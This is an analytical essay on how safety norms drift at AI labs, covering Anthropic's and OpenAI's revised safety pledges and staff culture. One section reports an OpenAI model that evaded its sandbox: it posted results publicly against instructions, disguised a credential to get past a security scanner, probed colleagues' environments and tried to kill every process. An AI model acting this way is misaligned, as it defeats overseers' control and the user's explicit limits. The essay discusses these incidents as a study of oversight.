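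Real risks need not double, and safeguards may improve faster than capabilities. A release is also far more than one trial, because people use a model millions of times. If a harm could occur in any ordinary conversation, a few weeks without it are good evidence that it is rare, but earlier models' records are much weaker evidence about a harm that requires an ability none of them had. Barkett and colleagues therefore recommend that labs produce fresh evidence of safety for each more capable generation, whatever happened with the previous one.

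### Applying the pattern to AI labs

Barkett and colleagues argue that four mechanisms preceded the Challenger, Three Mile Island and 737 MAX disasters and that all four now operate in AI labs. The first is production pressure, which they claim has reversed the burden of proof in AI development, as it did at NASA, so that people who want caution have to justify it. This is the boldest part of their case, and it is weakly supported. The works they cite for the reversal include a theoretical model of an AI race, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and a paper about the rhetoric of racing. These give reasons to expect a reversal, but none documents a meeting where a lab decided whether to release a model.

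On this account, benchmarks can give a lab false assurance, as past releases can. When a model passes its tests and nothing goes wrong after release, the lab may conclude that both the model and the tests were good. But the lab could see the same result if the model were dangerous and the tests had missed the danger.

Vaughan uses "structural secrecy" to describe how division of labour and reporting lines keep information from the people who need it, even when nobody is hiding anything. The officials responsible for launching Challenger did not know about Mulloy's constraint or his six waivers. Barkett and colleagues suggest that safety researchers' concerns may similarly fail to reach or influence the people who decide on releases, and cite researchers who left labs and complained publicly that products came before safety. Such complaints are only partly evidence of structural secrecy, since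 a manager who hears a concern and rejects it has received the information.

Weakened oversight is the easiest of the four to document. NASA had safety staff, but the Presidential Commission found that nobody thought to invite one of them to the teleconference on the eve of the launch. Boeing employees did much of the certification work that the Federal Aviation Administration was meant to oversee. AI labs write their own safety frameworks, run most of the tests and decide what the results mean, and Barkett and colleagues add that the expertise to check the labs accumulates mainly inside them. However, AI is a new industry, and its oversight may have been weak from the start rather than weakened over time.

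NASA had a design standard that gas should not touch the rubber rings, so anyone could see how far practice had moved from it. AI labs have few such settled standards, so an observer who wants to test a claim of drift first has to establish what the standard used to be. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that failures in AI are also harder to measure than erosion in a rubber ring. They think this makes the danger greater, but it also makes the claim of drift harder to test.

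They also say their evidence is consistent with drift but does not prove it, and that it could equally reflect labs learning under difficult conditions. They accept that people in AI safety are much more aware of these dangers than people at NASA or Boeing were, but doubt that awareness is enough while the organisational structure stays the same. They chose their three cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they say the cases show how drift works rather than how often it ends in failure.

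The choice of cases is a bigger problem than this suggests. It has the same selection bias as Kroll and colleagues' disasters, so the four mechanisms may be just as common in organisations that never drifted. Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found these dynamics in every industry it examined, but the review covered research that applied the idea of normalised deviance, so this result was likely.

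They had no internal records from AI labs either, which could test the idea without waiting for a disaster. A researcher could take every anomaly a lab logged over several years and check whether responses to similar anomalies weakened over time. Weakening mainly before important launches would be good evidence of drift. If responses weakened after experiments had shown that a particular anomaly was harmless, the lab would have been learning.

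Barkett and colleagues propose a version of this test for public documents. Changes to safety policies should follow new safety information if labs are learning, and competitive events if labs are drifting. But the two often coincide. A rival's release of a much more capable model increases commercial pressure and also reveals something new about what models can do.

### OpenAI's pause and restart

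OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a hard case for any theory of drift. The company stopped and then resumed internal use of a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model was valuable, having recently disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. But when it reached the limits of its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, it often looked for a way around them. In one incident it spent an hour finding a weakness and then posted results on a public site, although its user had told it to post them only on the company's internal channel. In another it disguised a credential to get past a security scanner.

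Earlier models had stopped when they met the sandbox's limits. They had barely tested it, so their good behaviour was weak evidence that it was secure. OpenAI discovered the problem with relying on their record only when it used a more persistent model.

OpenAI then did the opposite of what NASA had done in several ways. The commission found that NASA's managers never called for keeping the shuttle on the ground until the joint was fixed, whereas OpenAI stopped using the model. It turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also built a monitor that can pause the work and that examines the model's whole sequence of actions, since each step can look harmless alone. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed situations where the model had misbehaved and found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour.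 Those who wanted the model back thus had to produce some evidence that it was safer.

Other details could be the beginning of drift. The replay covered a small set of situations, and OpenAI itself judged everything the safeguards missed to be low severity. In one case the model tried, without good reason, to enter other employees' computing environments, and failed. In another it issued a command to kill every process it could on the machine it was using, but the command timed out. The harm might have been small even if both attempts had succeeded. But if OpenAI rated them low partly because they failed, it was reasoning as NASA did when it took an O-ring that had burned but still sealed as proof of a safety margin.

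A similar concern is that when the monitor pauses a session, the user decides whether to continue. OpenAI intends this for false alarms, which any monitor will produce. But the user also wants the work finished, much as Mulloy was responsible both for the launch constraint and for getting the boosters ready to fly. If users approve nearly every paused session within seconds, the monitor will become a formality even though everyone follows the procedure.

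OpenAI also says it has kept adjusting the system to reduce unnecessary interruptions without weakening the safeguards. This could be an improvement, because people stop paying attention to alarms that go off constantly. But a company drifting towards unsafe practice would describe its adjustments the same way, and probably believe the description. Rerunning the replay after each adjustment would help distinguish improvement from drift, provided the set of situations grew as new incidents occurred.

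OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. How reassuring this is depends on the number of long sessions in those weeks, which the company does not give. If there were 24, the calculation is the same as for the shuttle. OpenAI's agents escaped from an evaluation and attacked Hugging Face that July, but this doesn't answer the question because it arose in testing rather than in this internal use.

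OpenAI's later decisions would be better evidence than the pause itself of whether the company was learning or drifting. It would be learning if it defined a serious incident before the next one occurred, let someone who did not need the model judge whether an incident met that definition, and paused again when one did. It would be drifting if the model did something as serious as the acts that led to the pause and staff recorded it as low-severity because they had already accepted something similar.

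## Safety pledges that companies have rewritten

Safety standards can loosen gradually while the written rules stay the same, but labs have also changed the rules. Labs publish their safety frameworks, so anyone can compare the old wording with the new. The most important changes are to promises to stop training or releasing models when safety measures fall behind. Anthropic made such a promise in 2023 and withdrew most of it in February 2026.

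### Anthropic's promise to pause

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) set out AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the American government's rules for handling dangerous germs. Higher levels covered models with more dangerous capabilities and required stricter security and limits on use. If Anthropic became able to build more powerful models before it could meet the requirements for them, it pledged to stop making its models more powerful, delay releasing them, or both. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

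A model's level would depend on how much danger it added to the world, but in a footnote Anthropic excluded other companies' language models from the comparison. It wrote that other models posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

Anthropic's early revisions to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* changed details and added an exception for rivals, but version 2.2 still required the company to restrict release and further scaling if it could not show that its safeguards were good enough. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because the shorter interval had made teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones. The same revision allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent measures, which weakened the position it had taken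 on rivals in 2023. In its public log of changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted to small lapses under the first version, such as finishing a round of tests three days late. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the next level's tests before building models at the current level. In May 2025, the month it first applied its third level of safeguards, it widened the group of insiders whose thefts that level did not have to prevent.

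Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) drops most of an earlier promise about when the company would stop development. It divides safety measures into those Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" on its own. The policy also adds promises to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and a report on the risks of Anthropic's models every three to six months, which outside experts will review in some circumstances.

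### Why Anthropic gave up pausing alone

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. It argues that if one company paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. This could make the world less safe. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

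In a post accompanying the new version, Anthropic (2026) also assessed how the old policy had worked. It said the policy had pushed staff to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months, and helped to inform early AI laws. But Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, and this mostly did not happen. It was also much harder than Anthropic expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials were also inconclusive, and more powerful models appeared before the trials finished. Meanwhile,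 American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the higher levels alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic wrote that it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's intended spirit.

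In Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, Shakeel Hashim reports further reasons from two people closely involved. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, argued that a company that stopped training frontier models while others continued would have no real credibility to talk about risks. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to originate this type of policy, said that the old commitments created pressure to understate models' capabilities in internal risk assessments. This is plausible, given that Mulloy waived his own launch constraint six times at NASA. A rule that is too damaging to obey may distort the measurements that are supposed to trigger it. But a lab could also respond to that pressure by keeping the rule and having outsiders take the measurements.

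The strength of the argument against a lone pause depends on the kind of danger. Somebody who wants help making a weapon needs only one model that will help, so if a rival already offers one, withholding a second does little good. Accidents inside a lab are different, because each lab that builds a model capable of escaping or sabotaging its developer adds a separate risk. Suppose two labs each have an independent 5% chance of causing such a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then 9.75%, and it falls to 5% if one lab pauses. The pause would make the world less safe only if it nearly doubled the other lab's risk. It might do so if the pausing lab's research had kept the other lab's models under control, but Anthropic gives no estimate of that effect in its argument. Hashim grants that Anthropic would not make things worse by releasing a dangerous model if OpenAI had already released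 one, which concedes too much for accidents of this sort.

He still objects to the change. In his view, the first policy expressed a principle that should guide all AI development, which was not to build what you cannot confidently make safe. He also thinks "will not" would be more accurate where Anthropic writes that it "cannot" commit to something alone. He is right about pausing, since any company can pause alone if it accepts the consequences. "Cannot" may be literally true of security against state hackers, but a company that cannot protect a model can still decline to build it.

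### A promise that depends on rivals

Version 3.0 still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it must delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, it must delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to copy it, but not necessarily a delay.

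A safety pledge conditional on rivals' behavior can still bind when it is needed if the company is in the lead. Its model would be the most dangerous in existence, nobody else could supply a substitute, and delay would use up a valuable commercial advantage. The objection that such a pledge binds only when it is not needed is much stronger when a careless rival is level or ahead, because commercial pressure is then at its highest and Anthropic has no duty to delay.

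The new version also changes what Anthropic must do when it is uncertain. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a danger threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. Now Anthropic has no duty to delay if it cannot tell how advanced or how careful its rivals are. It writes that in many cases it will not have enough information to know which situation it is in. The condition that *all* competitors have strong safeguards is especially hard to confirm. If there were four competitors, and Anthropic had an independent 70% chance of confirming each one's safeguards, it could confirm all four only 24% of the time.

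After readers asked for clarification, Anthropic added in April 2026 that it remained free to pause in other circumstances. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) says the company "would strongly consider pausing" even where no listed commitment applies. In November 2026, Amodei announced a delay to Anthropic's next training run, which suggests that the company will sometimes use this freedom. But an engineer who wants a delay can no longer point to a rule that requires one, and has to win the argument each time.

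A company can also change when a promise applies without changing the promise itself. In version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the duty to delay applied to models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. By version 3.4, it applied only if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress doubled and automated research was plausibly a large part of the reason. The threshold would not be crossed if AI tools made research dramatically faster than it would have been without them but other obstacles kept overall progress steady. Anthropic explained that it wanted to catch the start of runaway self-improvement and had found this difficult to define. That reason concerns the danger, but the clarification also removes one way the duty could have applied.

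In May 2026 Anthropic revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in its safety policy. The threshold had covered models that could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team with expert support, but it now covers models that can stand in for one of the few world-leading specialists such a project would need. A model could easily meet the earlier threshold without meeting the new one. Other revisions made the policy stricter, such as one in April that gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to approve outside reviewers.

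### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI adopted a clause about rivals six months after Anthropic first did. OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk", according to Fortune (2025). It revised its framework in April 2025 and said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had actually changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

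In one respect, outsiders can check these conditions more easily than those in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, because they depend on a rival's public release rather than its secret plans. OpenAI could also meet them fairly easily. Once a rival has released a dangerous system, OpenAI could argue that a second one adds little to the overall risk. And if "more protective" means more protective than that rival, modest safeguards would be enough, because the rival is assumed to lack comparable ones.

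Fortune reported that experts were divided over OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework. Some praised its clearer risk categories and its attention to newer threats, such as models that evade safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's commentary, described the new structure as more sensible but not "much of a commitment", because OpenAI had not specified how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

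In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. That August it announced a rewrite, which Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links to the attack on Hugging Face and to Astra's cyber capabilities. Most of the framework dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it covered were theoretical, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. OpenAI also paused some work on its models at the same time, although Anthropic had said days earlier that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. OpenAI's clause about rivals therefore did not stop it from acting cautiously when a leading rival was not slowing down.

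### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) is the broadest comparison of these changes. Seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. They chose their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C and Meta with a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

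The index concludes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally when they approach danger thresholds, some citing conditions about competitors. Its reviewers argue that this has undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The institute asks Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding on pause commitments" and says it is unclear which body inside the company could halt a release independently of its executives. Its main recommendations to Meta cover measurable thresholds, audits and whistleblower protection, but not the pause. The summary finding does not distinguish companies that weakened a pledge from those that voided one, so the four cases may differ considerably in seriousness.

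The Future of Life Institute is not a neutral observer. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that it has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company took part in the institute's own survey, which may partly explain why the four companies that did not respond received the four lowest scores. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that publish their models for others to adapt, because those companies' customers choose the safety controls.

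These leanings affect the grades more than the finding about pauses, which readers can check for Anthropic and OpenAI by comparing documents. They also affect how reviewers interpret that finding. Stuart Russell, one of the seven reviewers, said in a statement published by the Future of Life Institute that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents show only that the companies no longer promise to hold back in every such case.

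### Telling erosion from learning

The timing test that Barkett and colleagues proposed is hard to apply when safety news and competitive events coincide, so it helps to look also at whether the company changed its rule because of new evidence about the danger or only because of what its rivals did. The norm behind the rule has eroded if the company would have kept the rule had its rivals been more careful. A company that would have changed the rule anyway, because a test proved unreliable or a feared capability proved harmless, is acting on what it has learned.

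The change must also follow from the evidence. If models turn out to be more dangerous than expected, that is a reason for a stricter or better-designed rule, but it cannot by itself justify a looser one.

| Change | Reason the company gave | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic tests every six months instead of three (October 2024) | Frequent rounds made the tests less thorough | Learning |
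| Anthropic stops promising to define the next level's tests in advance (March 2025) | Needless complexity | Neither; the reason is convenience |
| Anthropic (October 2024) and OpenAI (April 2025) allow themselves to relax their requirements if a rival goes ahead without comparable safeguards | A rival's conduct could change the risks | Erosion |
| Anthropic excludes more insiders from a security standard (May 2025) | Theft by a few employees adds little to the risks in question | Unclear |
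| Anthropic gives up pausing alone (February 2026) | Rivals, politics, unclear thresholds and the limits of what one company can do | Mostly erosion |
| OpenAI begins a rewrite (August 2026) | Dangers that were theoretical in 2023 had become real | Learning, if the new rules are at least as strict |

It is unclear whether Anthropic made the insider exclusion because of something it had learned. The reason it gave was about the danger, but it changed the rule in the same month that it first had to comply with it. An internal analysis from well before that deadline would suggest that the change did come from learning.

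Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause even if rivals did not is the hardest case to judge, because the company learned between 2023 and 2026 that its thresholds were ambiguous, that governments were slow to act and that no single company could put some safeguards in place alone. But none of this showed that the models were less dangerous than it had thought. An ambiguous test is a reason to improve the test or be more careful, and Anthropic says it took precautions when its tests were ambiguous. Its argument for dropping the pledge rested on what rivals might do, but their behaviour had not yet changed in the way it feared.

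A norm can erode for good reasons. If Anthropic is right that pausing alone would leave the world less safe, keeping the promise would have been a mistake, and withdrawing it openly was better than breaking it quietly later. The test here, however, is whether the norm still holds against competition, and after February 2026 it held only under conditions that competitors could remove. The Future of Life Institute notes a similar pattern in the labs' more recent statements supporting a slowdown. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of pausing, but only if other companies in several countries stopped at the same time, and no company offered to stop first.

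### Refusing the Pentagon

In the week it published version 3.0, Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand to allow the military "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic's terms forbade mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and Dario Amodei said the company could not "in good conscience" remove those limits. Transformer reports that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic until that Friday to comply. The government's options included declaring the company a risk to the military's supply chain or using emergency production powers to force it to obey. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic lost the contract because it refused.

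Anthropic's refusal is good evidence of a norm that persisted, by the definition of persistence used here. It is also puzzling, because the argument against pausing alone applied equally well to refusing. The Pentagon had just agreed with xAI to use its Grok model in classified systems. By refusing, Anthropic risked leaving the work to a company with fewer scruples and losing its own influence over how the military used AI.

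Part of the explanation is that losing a contract takes away one customer, whereas an indefinite pause in training threatens the product that every customer pays for. But the government threatened Anthropic with much more than the loss of the contract, and Anthropic could not have known how much it would lose.

The limits were also clearer than a capability threshold. The Pentagon was asking Anthropic to remove two named restrictions, which was harder to dispute than a test result. It is more difficult to tell whether a model has become dangerous enough to require a pause, as Anthropic's own assessment of its old policy describes at length, and people who want to continue can dispute the tests.

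Anthropic also judged the two questions by different standards. In version 3.0, it asked how pausing would affect the world's total risk, which always depends on what rivals do. Amodei's appeal to conscience concerned what Anthropic itself would take part in, and another company's willingness to do something does not make it acceptable. In the 2023 footnote about other companies' models, Anthropic had applied this second standard to catastrophic risk. Competition may therefore erode a norm more easily when a company justifies it by its effect on the whole industry than when it concerns what the company itself will not do. One refusal and one withdrawn promise are consistent with this but are too little evidence to establish it.

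The Future of Life Institute reports that between 2024 and 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses and began to seek defence work. Anthropic held to two exceptions, but it had already given up a much broader restriction. When interviewers later asked Amodei about Claude's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system. He maintained that the use did not violate the company's red lines, because a human had made the final decision. If Anthropic cannot see how the military uses its models, it can refuse to sign away a limit but has little means of knowing whether the military respects that limit.

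## Founding identity, hiring and departures

When Dario Amodei refused the Pentagon's demand on grounds of conscience, he was relying on an idea of what kind of company Anthropic is. Stuart Albert and David Whetten's *Organizational Identity* (1985), the standard account of such ideas, defines an organisation's identity as the features its members see as central, distinctive and lasting. Members seldom discuss it in quiet years, but Albert and Whetten expected the question to come up when an organisation starts, when it loses something that sustained its identity, such as a founder, and when it grows extremely fast. OpenAI has gone through all three in little more than a decade.

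They also described hybrid organisations, whose members hold two identities that don't usually go together. Their example was the research university, which is partly like a church and partly like a business. OpenAI became a hybrid in 2019, when the charity its founders had set up created a company to raise money. The charity's own activities then shrank, and its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, the form that American charities file each year, listed two employees. These figures understate the charity's influence, because it governed the company, which had a legal duty to pursue the charity's mission. But almost everybody at OpenAI worked in the business.

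A founding identity can outlast changes like this. The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued in *Social Structure and Organizations* (1965) that organisations keep features of the period in which they began long afterwards, which later scholars called imprinting. He gave three possible reasons: the original form may still be the most efficient, people may have acquired an interest in it and beliefs that justify it, or the organisation may face so little competition that it can survive with a worse form than the alternatives. The third reason doesn't apply to AI labs, which face strong competition, so their founding caution will last only if it is profitable or if people with influence are attached to it.

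Anthropic's founders brought beliefs about safety and charity to the company. Interconnects traces Anthropic to an early split within OpenAI and says the company often repeated at its founding that it did not want to feed an arms race. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* recounts that Amodei and his co-founder Jared Kaplan, while doctoral students, discussed on a car journey which charitable causes could do the most good. The seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the price when the company went public in November 2026. The pledge suggests that they want more than personal wealth, but it doesn't remove the commercial pressure. Shares meant for charity do more good if the company is worth more, so the founders have a moral as well as a financial reason to want growth.

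### What OpenAI means by "safety"

In *Organizational Identity, Image, and Adaptive Instability* (2000), Dennis Gioia, Majken Schultz and Kevin Corley argued that organisational identities are less durable than they seem. Members keep using the same labels for what their organisation stands for while gradually changing what they mean by them, so the identity feels continuous. The three thought this was largely good, because it lets an organisation adapt without its members feeling that they have betrayed it. The same process is dangerous for a safety norm, because members may not notice what they have given up.

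OpenAI's 2018 Charter listed "long-term safety" as one of four principles. Under that heading, OpenAI committed itself to the research needed to make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe. The Charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The safety principle also limited how OpenAI would compete. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

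In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five principles: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The words "safe" and "safety" appear three times in it and eight times in the shorter Charter. Altman discusses safety mostly under resilience, where he argues that no lab can ensure a good future alone and that society has to defend itself against risks such as engineered germs. He adds that OpenAI must still make its systems safe and work on alignment. He also expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". This resembles the Charter's old pledge to stop and assist, but that pledge was a commitment with a suggested trigger, while Altman is stating an expectation.

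OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) supported independent audits before new releases and public standards for when a lab should stop a training run. It also raised the possibility that the most advanced labs might at some point agree to limit the growth of the computing power they use for new models. None of these proposals appears in the 2026 principles. Over eight years, OpenAI's emphasis moved from what it would give up itself, to rules that all the leading labs might accept, and then to defences that the whole of society would build.

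Altman explains part of this. He recalls that OpenAI was nervous about releasing GPT-2, an early language model, and calls this "a misplaced worry" that led the company to discover iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in stages and learning from how people use them. OpenAI did learn from evidence here, but GPT-2 is weak evidence about far more capable models. Altman's explanation also doesn't cover why the pledge to stop competing is missing. In the same document, he promises to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but he doesn't mention the pledge. The Charter, which contains the pledge, is still on OpenAI's website, so it is unclear whether the pledge still applies.

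The press paid more attention to a change in the mission that OpenAI reports to the tax authorities. Ebrahim, in *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, noticed that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from the mission in its return for 2024, which became public in November 2025. At least one earlier return also lacked the word, although Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, wrote that it had appeared in all of them.

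| Tax year | What the mission said about safety | "Unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"? |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2020 | OpenAI wants to "help the world build safe AI technology" | Yes |
| 2021 | OpenAI will "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | Yes |
| 2022–2023 | As in 2021, and the AI "safely benefits humanity" | Yes |
| 2024 | Nothing | No |

"Safely" was therefore in the mission for only two years. Willison (2026) compared the returns in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* and found the same. OpenAI also removed a promise about safe AI that had been there from the start. The one remaining sentence, about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, was already the mission in the 2018 Charter. Gioino quotes OpenAI's explanation that the words and approach changed "to serve the same goal", and that it planned to reach this goal mainly by trying to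 build safe AGI.

Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, takes the change to OpenAI's mission statement as an explicit signal that the company now puts profit above safety. The timing suggests a slightly different reading, that OpenAI was updating the statement to match financial obligations it had already taken on. In October 2024 OpenAI took $6.6 billion from investors, and Gioino reports that this would turn into debt unless the company restructured. About six weeks later, Altman signed the 2023 tax return, which still claimed that OpenAI was unconstrained by financial return. By then the claim was no longer true in any ordinary sense, so deleting it a year later made the mission a more accurate description of the company.

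Ebrahim is more convincing when he says that the boards will be harder to hold to account for safety if their mission doesn't mention it. Willison points out that the wording has some legal weight, since the tax authorities can use it to judge whether a charity deserves its exemption. But Gioino exaggerates the charity's loss of control when she writes that it "ceded 74% control". Others own 74% of the company, but WTOP News reports that the agreement of October 2025 left the charity's board in charge of the business. The charity has also become an active donor again, and in March 2026 it pledged $1 billion in grants over a year for causes including health research and reducing AI's effects on jobs and mental health. These grants could do a great deal of good without affecting how the charity's subsidiary builds AI. Brian Mittendorf, a professor of accounting, told WTOP News that an equally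 important question is whether OpenAI's product serves humanity as the company once envisioned.

OpenAI fits Gioia, Schultz and Corley's account only in part, because the label became less prominent as its meaning changed. Anthropic fits better because it still describes itself as a safety company, though what it means by safety has changed. In 2023 it meant that the company would stop if it could not meet its own requirements. Since February 2026 it has mostly meant that the company will stop if its rivals' position allows it to. An employee who joined in 2023 because of the earlier promise could still agree with every public statement about the company's identity, even though that promise no longer holds.

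### Start-ups that changed their founding model

James Baron, Michael Hannan and Diane Burton of the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies studied what happens to staff when a company departs from its founders' plan. From the mid-1990s the project followed almost 200 young technology companies in Silicon Valley. The researchers asked founders how they had originally pictured the organisation, and asked chief executives how they pictured it now. They classified the answers by why people would stay (attachment to the company, interesting work or pay), how the company would coordinate them, and whether it chose recruits for their skills, their potential or their fit with colleagues. Most of the plans resembled one of five models:

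- star, in which a company hires people of exceptional potential and gives them challenging work and independence
- engineering, in which it hires for particular skills and relies on interesting work and pressure from peers
- commitment, in which it hires people who fit its values and wants them to feel they belong
- bureaucracy, in which it hires for skills and relies on formal rules
- autocracy, in which it pays people to do specified tasks under close supervision

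In *Labor Pains* (2001), Baron, Hannan and Burton reported that companies that changed their model lost more employees afterwards. The extra departures were concentrated among the longest-serving employees, which the researchers attributed to disenchantment. Higher turnover was associated with worse performance. An AI lab that abandons its founding model may therefore lose the people who remember why it had particular rules, even if no manager wants them to leave.

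The study has limits as a guide to AI labs. A company's difficulties may cause both the change in its employment model and the departures. An employment model is also different from a safety norm, because a company could keep hiring for cultural fit while changing the culture. Still, OpenAI's history resembles the pattern. In 2024, Interconnects described the company as completing a transition from a quirky research organisation to "the ChatGPT company". Co-founders and other important employees were leaving at the time, including Jan Leike, who had led a safety team. Anthropic looks more like the commitment model, and its staff have stayed partly for what the company stands for, so a change of direction would be particularly damaging to it.

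### How a culture survives growth

A lab that hires fast will soon consist mostly of people who were not there when its norms formed, even if nobody changes its organizational model. Richard Harrison and Glenn Carroll modeled this problem mathematically in *Keeping the Faith* (1991). They scored each simulated employee on how closely that person's values matched the ones management wanted. The average score changed as the company hired people with varying scores, managers and colleagues influenced one another, and people left, with poor fits more likely to go.

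In most of Harrison and Carroll's simulations, employees' average fit with the culture management wanted settled at a stable level. Fast growth and high turnover sometimes strengthened the culture, because newcomers are easier to influence than veterans and the people who leave are often those who never fitted in. This is reassuring for a company whose leaders want the safety norm to survive. But if managers come to care more about speed, the employees who hold that norm will be the ones who fit badly, and the same processes will remove them.

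Suppose a lab has 1,000 staff, 80% of whom hold a safety norm. In one year, 15% of those who hold it and 10% of the others leave. The lab doubles in size, and 40% of its recruits already hold the norm. Colleagues then persuade 30% of the staff who don't hold the norm to adopt it.

| Stage | Hold the norm | Do not | Share holding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| After departures | 680 | 180 | 79% |
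| After 1,140 recruits join | 1,136 | 864 | 57% |
| After persuasion | 1,395 | 605 | 70% |

Departures barely change the share of staff who hold the norm. If those who held it had been no more likely to leave than anyone else, the share after hiring would have been 58% instead of 57%. The proportion of recruits who hold the norm matters most. If 50% of them had held it, the share would have been about 63%, and if 80% had, growth would barely have lowered the share. Once persuasion is included, it matters about as much as recruitment, since raising either the proportion of recruits who already hold the norm or the proportion persuaded by ten percentage points adds about four points to the final share.

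Over several years, the norm survives as the majority view only with persuasion. If every year follows the same pattern, the share of staff who hold the norm settles at about 65% with persuasion, but falls to 39% without it, just below the share among recruits. The example leaves out people who lose the norm under the influence of colleagues. It also counts everyone equally, although a head of research who holds the norm can affect far more decisions than a new salesperson who doesn't.

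Real labs have grown faster than this. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025, wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* that the company grew from a little over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 during his year there, and that by the end he was in the top 30% by length of service. If the invented lab had tripled instead of doubling, the share after hiring would have been 51%. The *New York Times* put Anthropic's staff at 160 in July 2023, and Amodei spoke of about 2,500 in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026, so Anthropic had been doubling roughly every eight months. Amodei also said that he spends a third or more of his time on the company's culture. Harrison and Carroll would call this influence from management, and a chief executive would have to exert it for a norm to survive growth at that speed.

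Neither company publishes how many of its recruits already hold the norm, which is the figure that matters most. A lab can raise that number by choosing people who care about safety, much as the agency Tilcsik studied hired people who believed in its policy. But a lab that triples in size in a year may not find enough recruits who share its founders' worries.

### People who left and people who stayed

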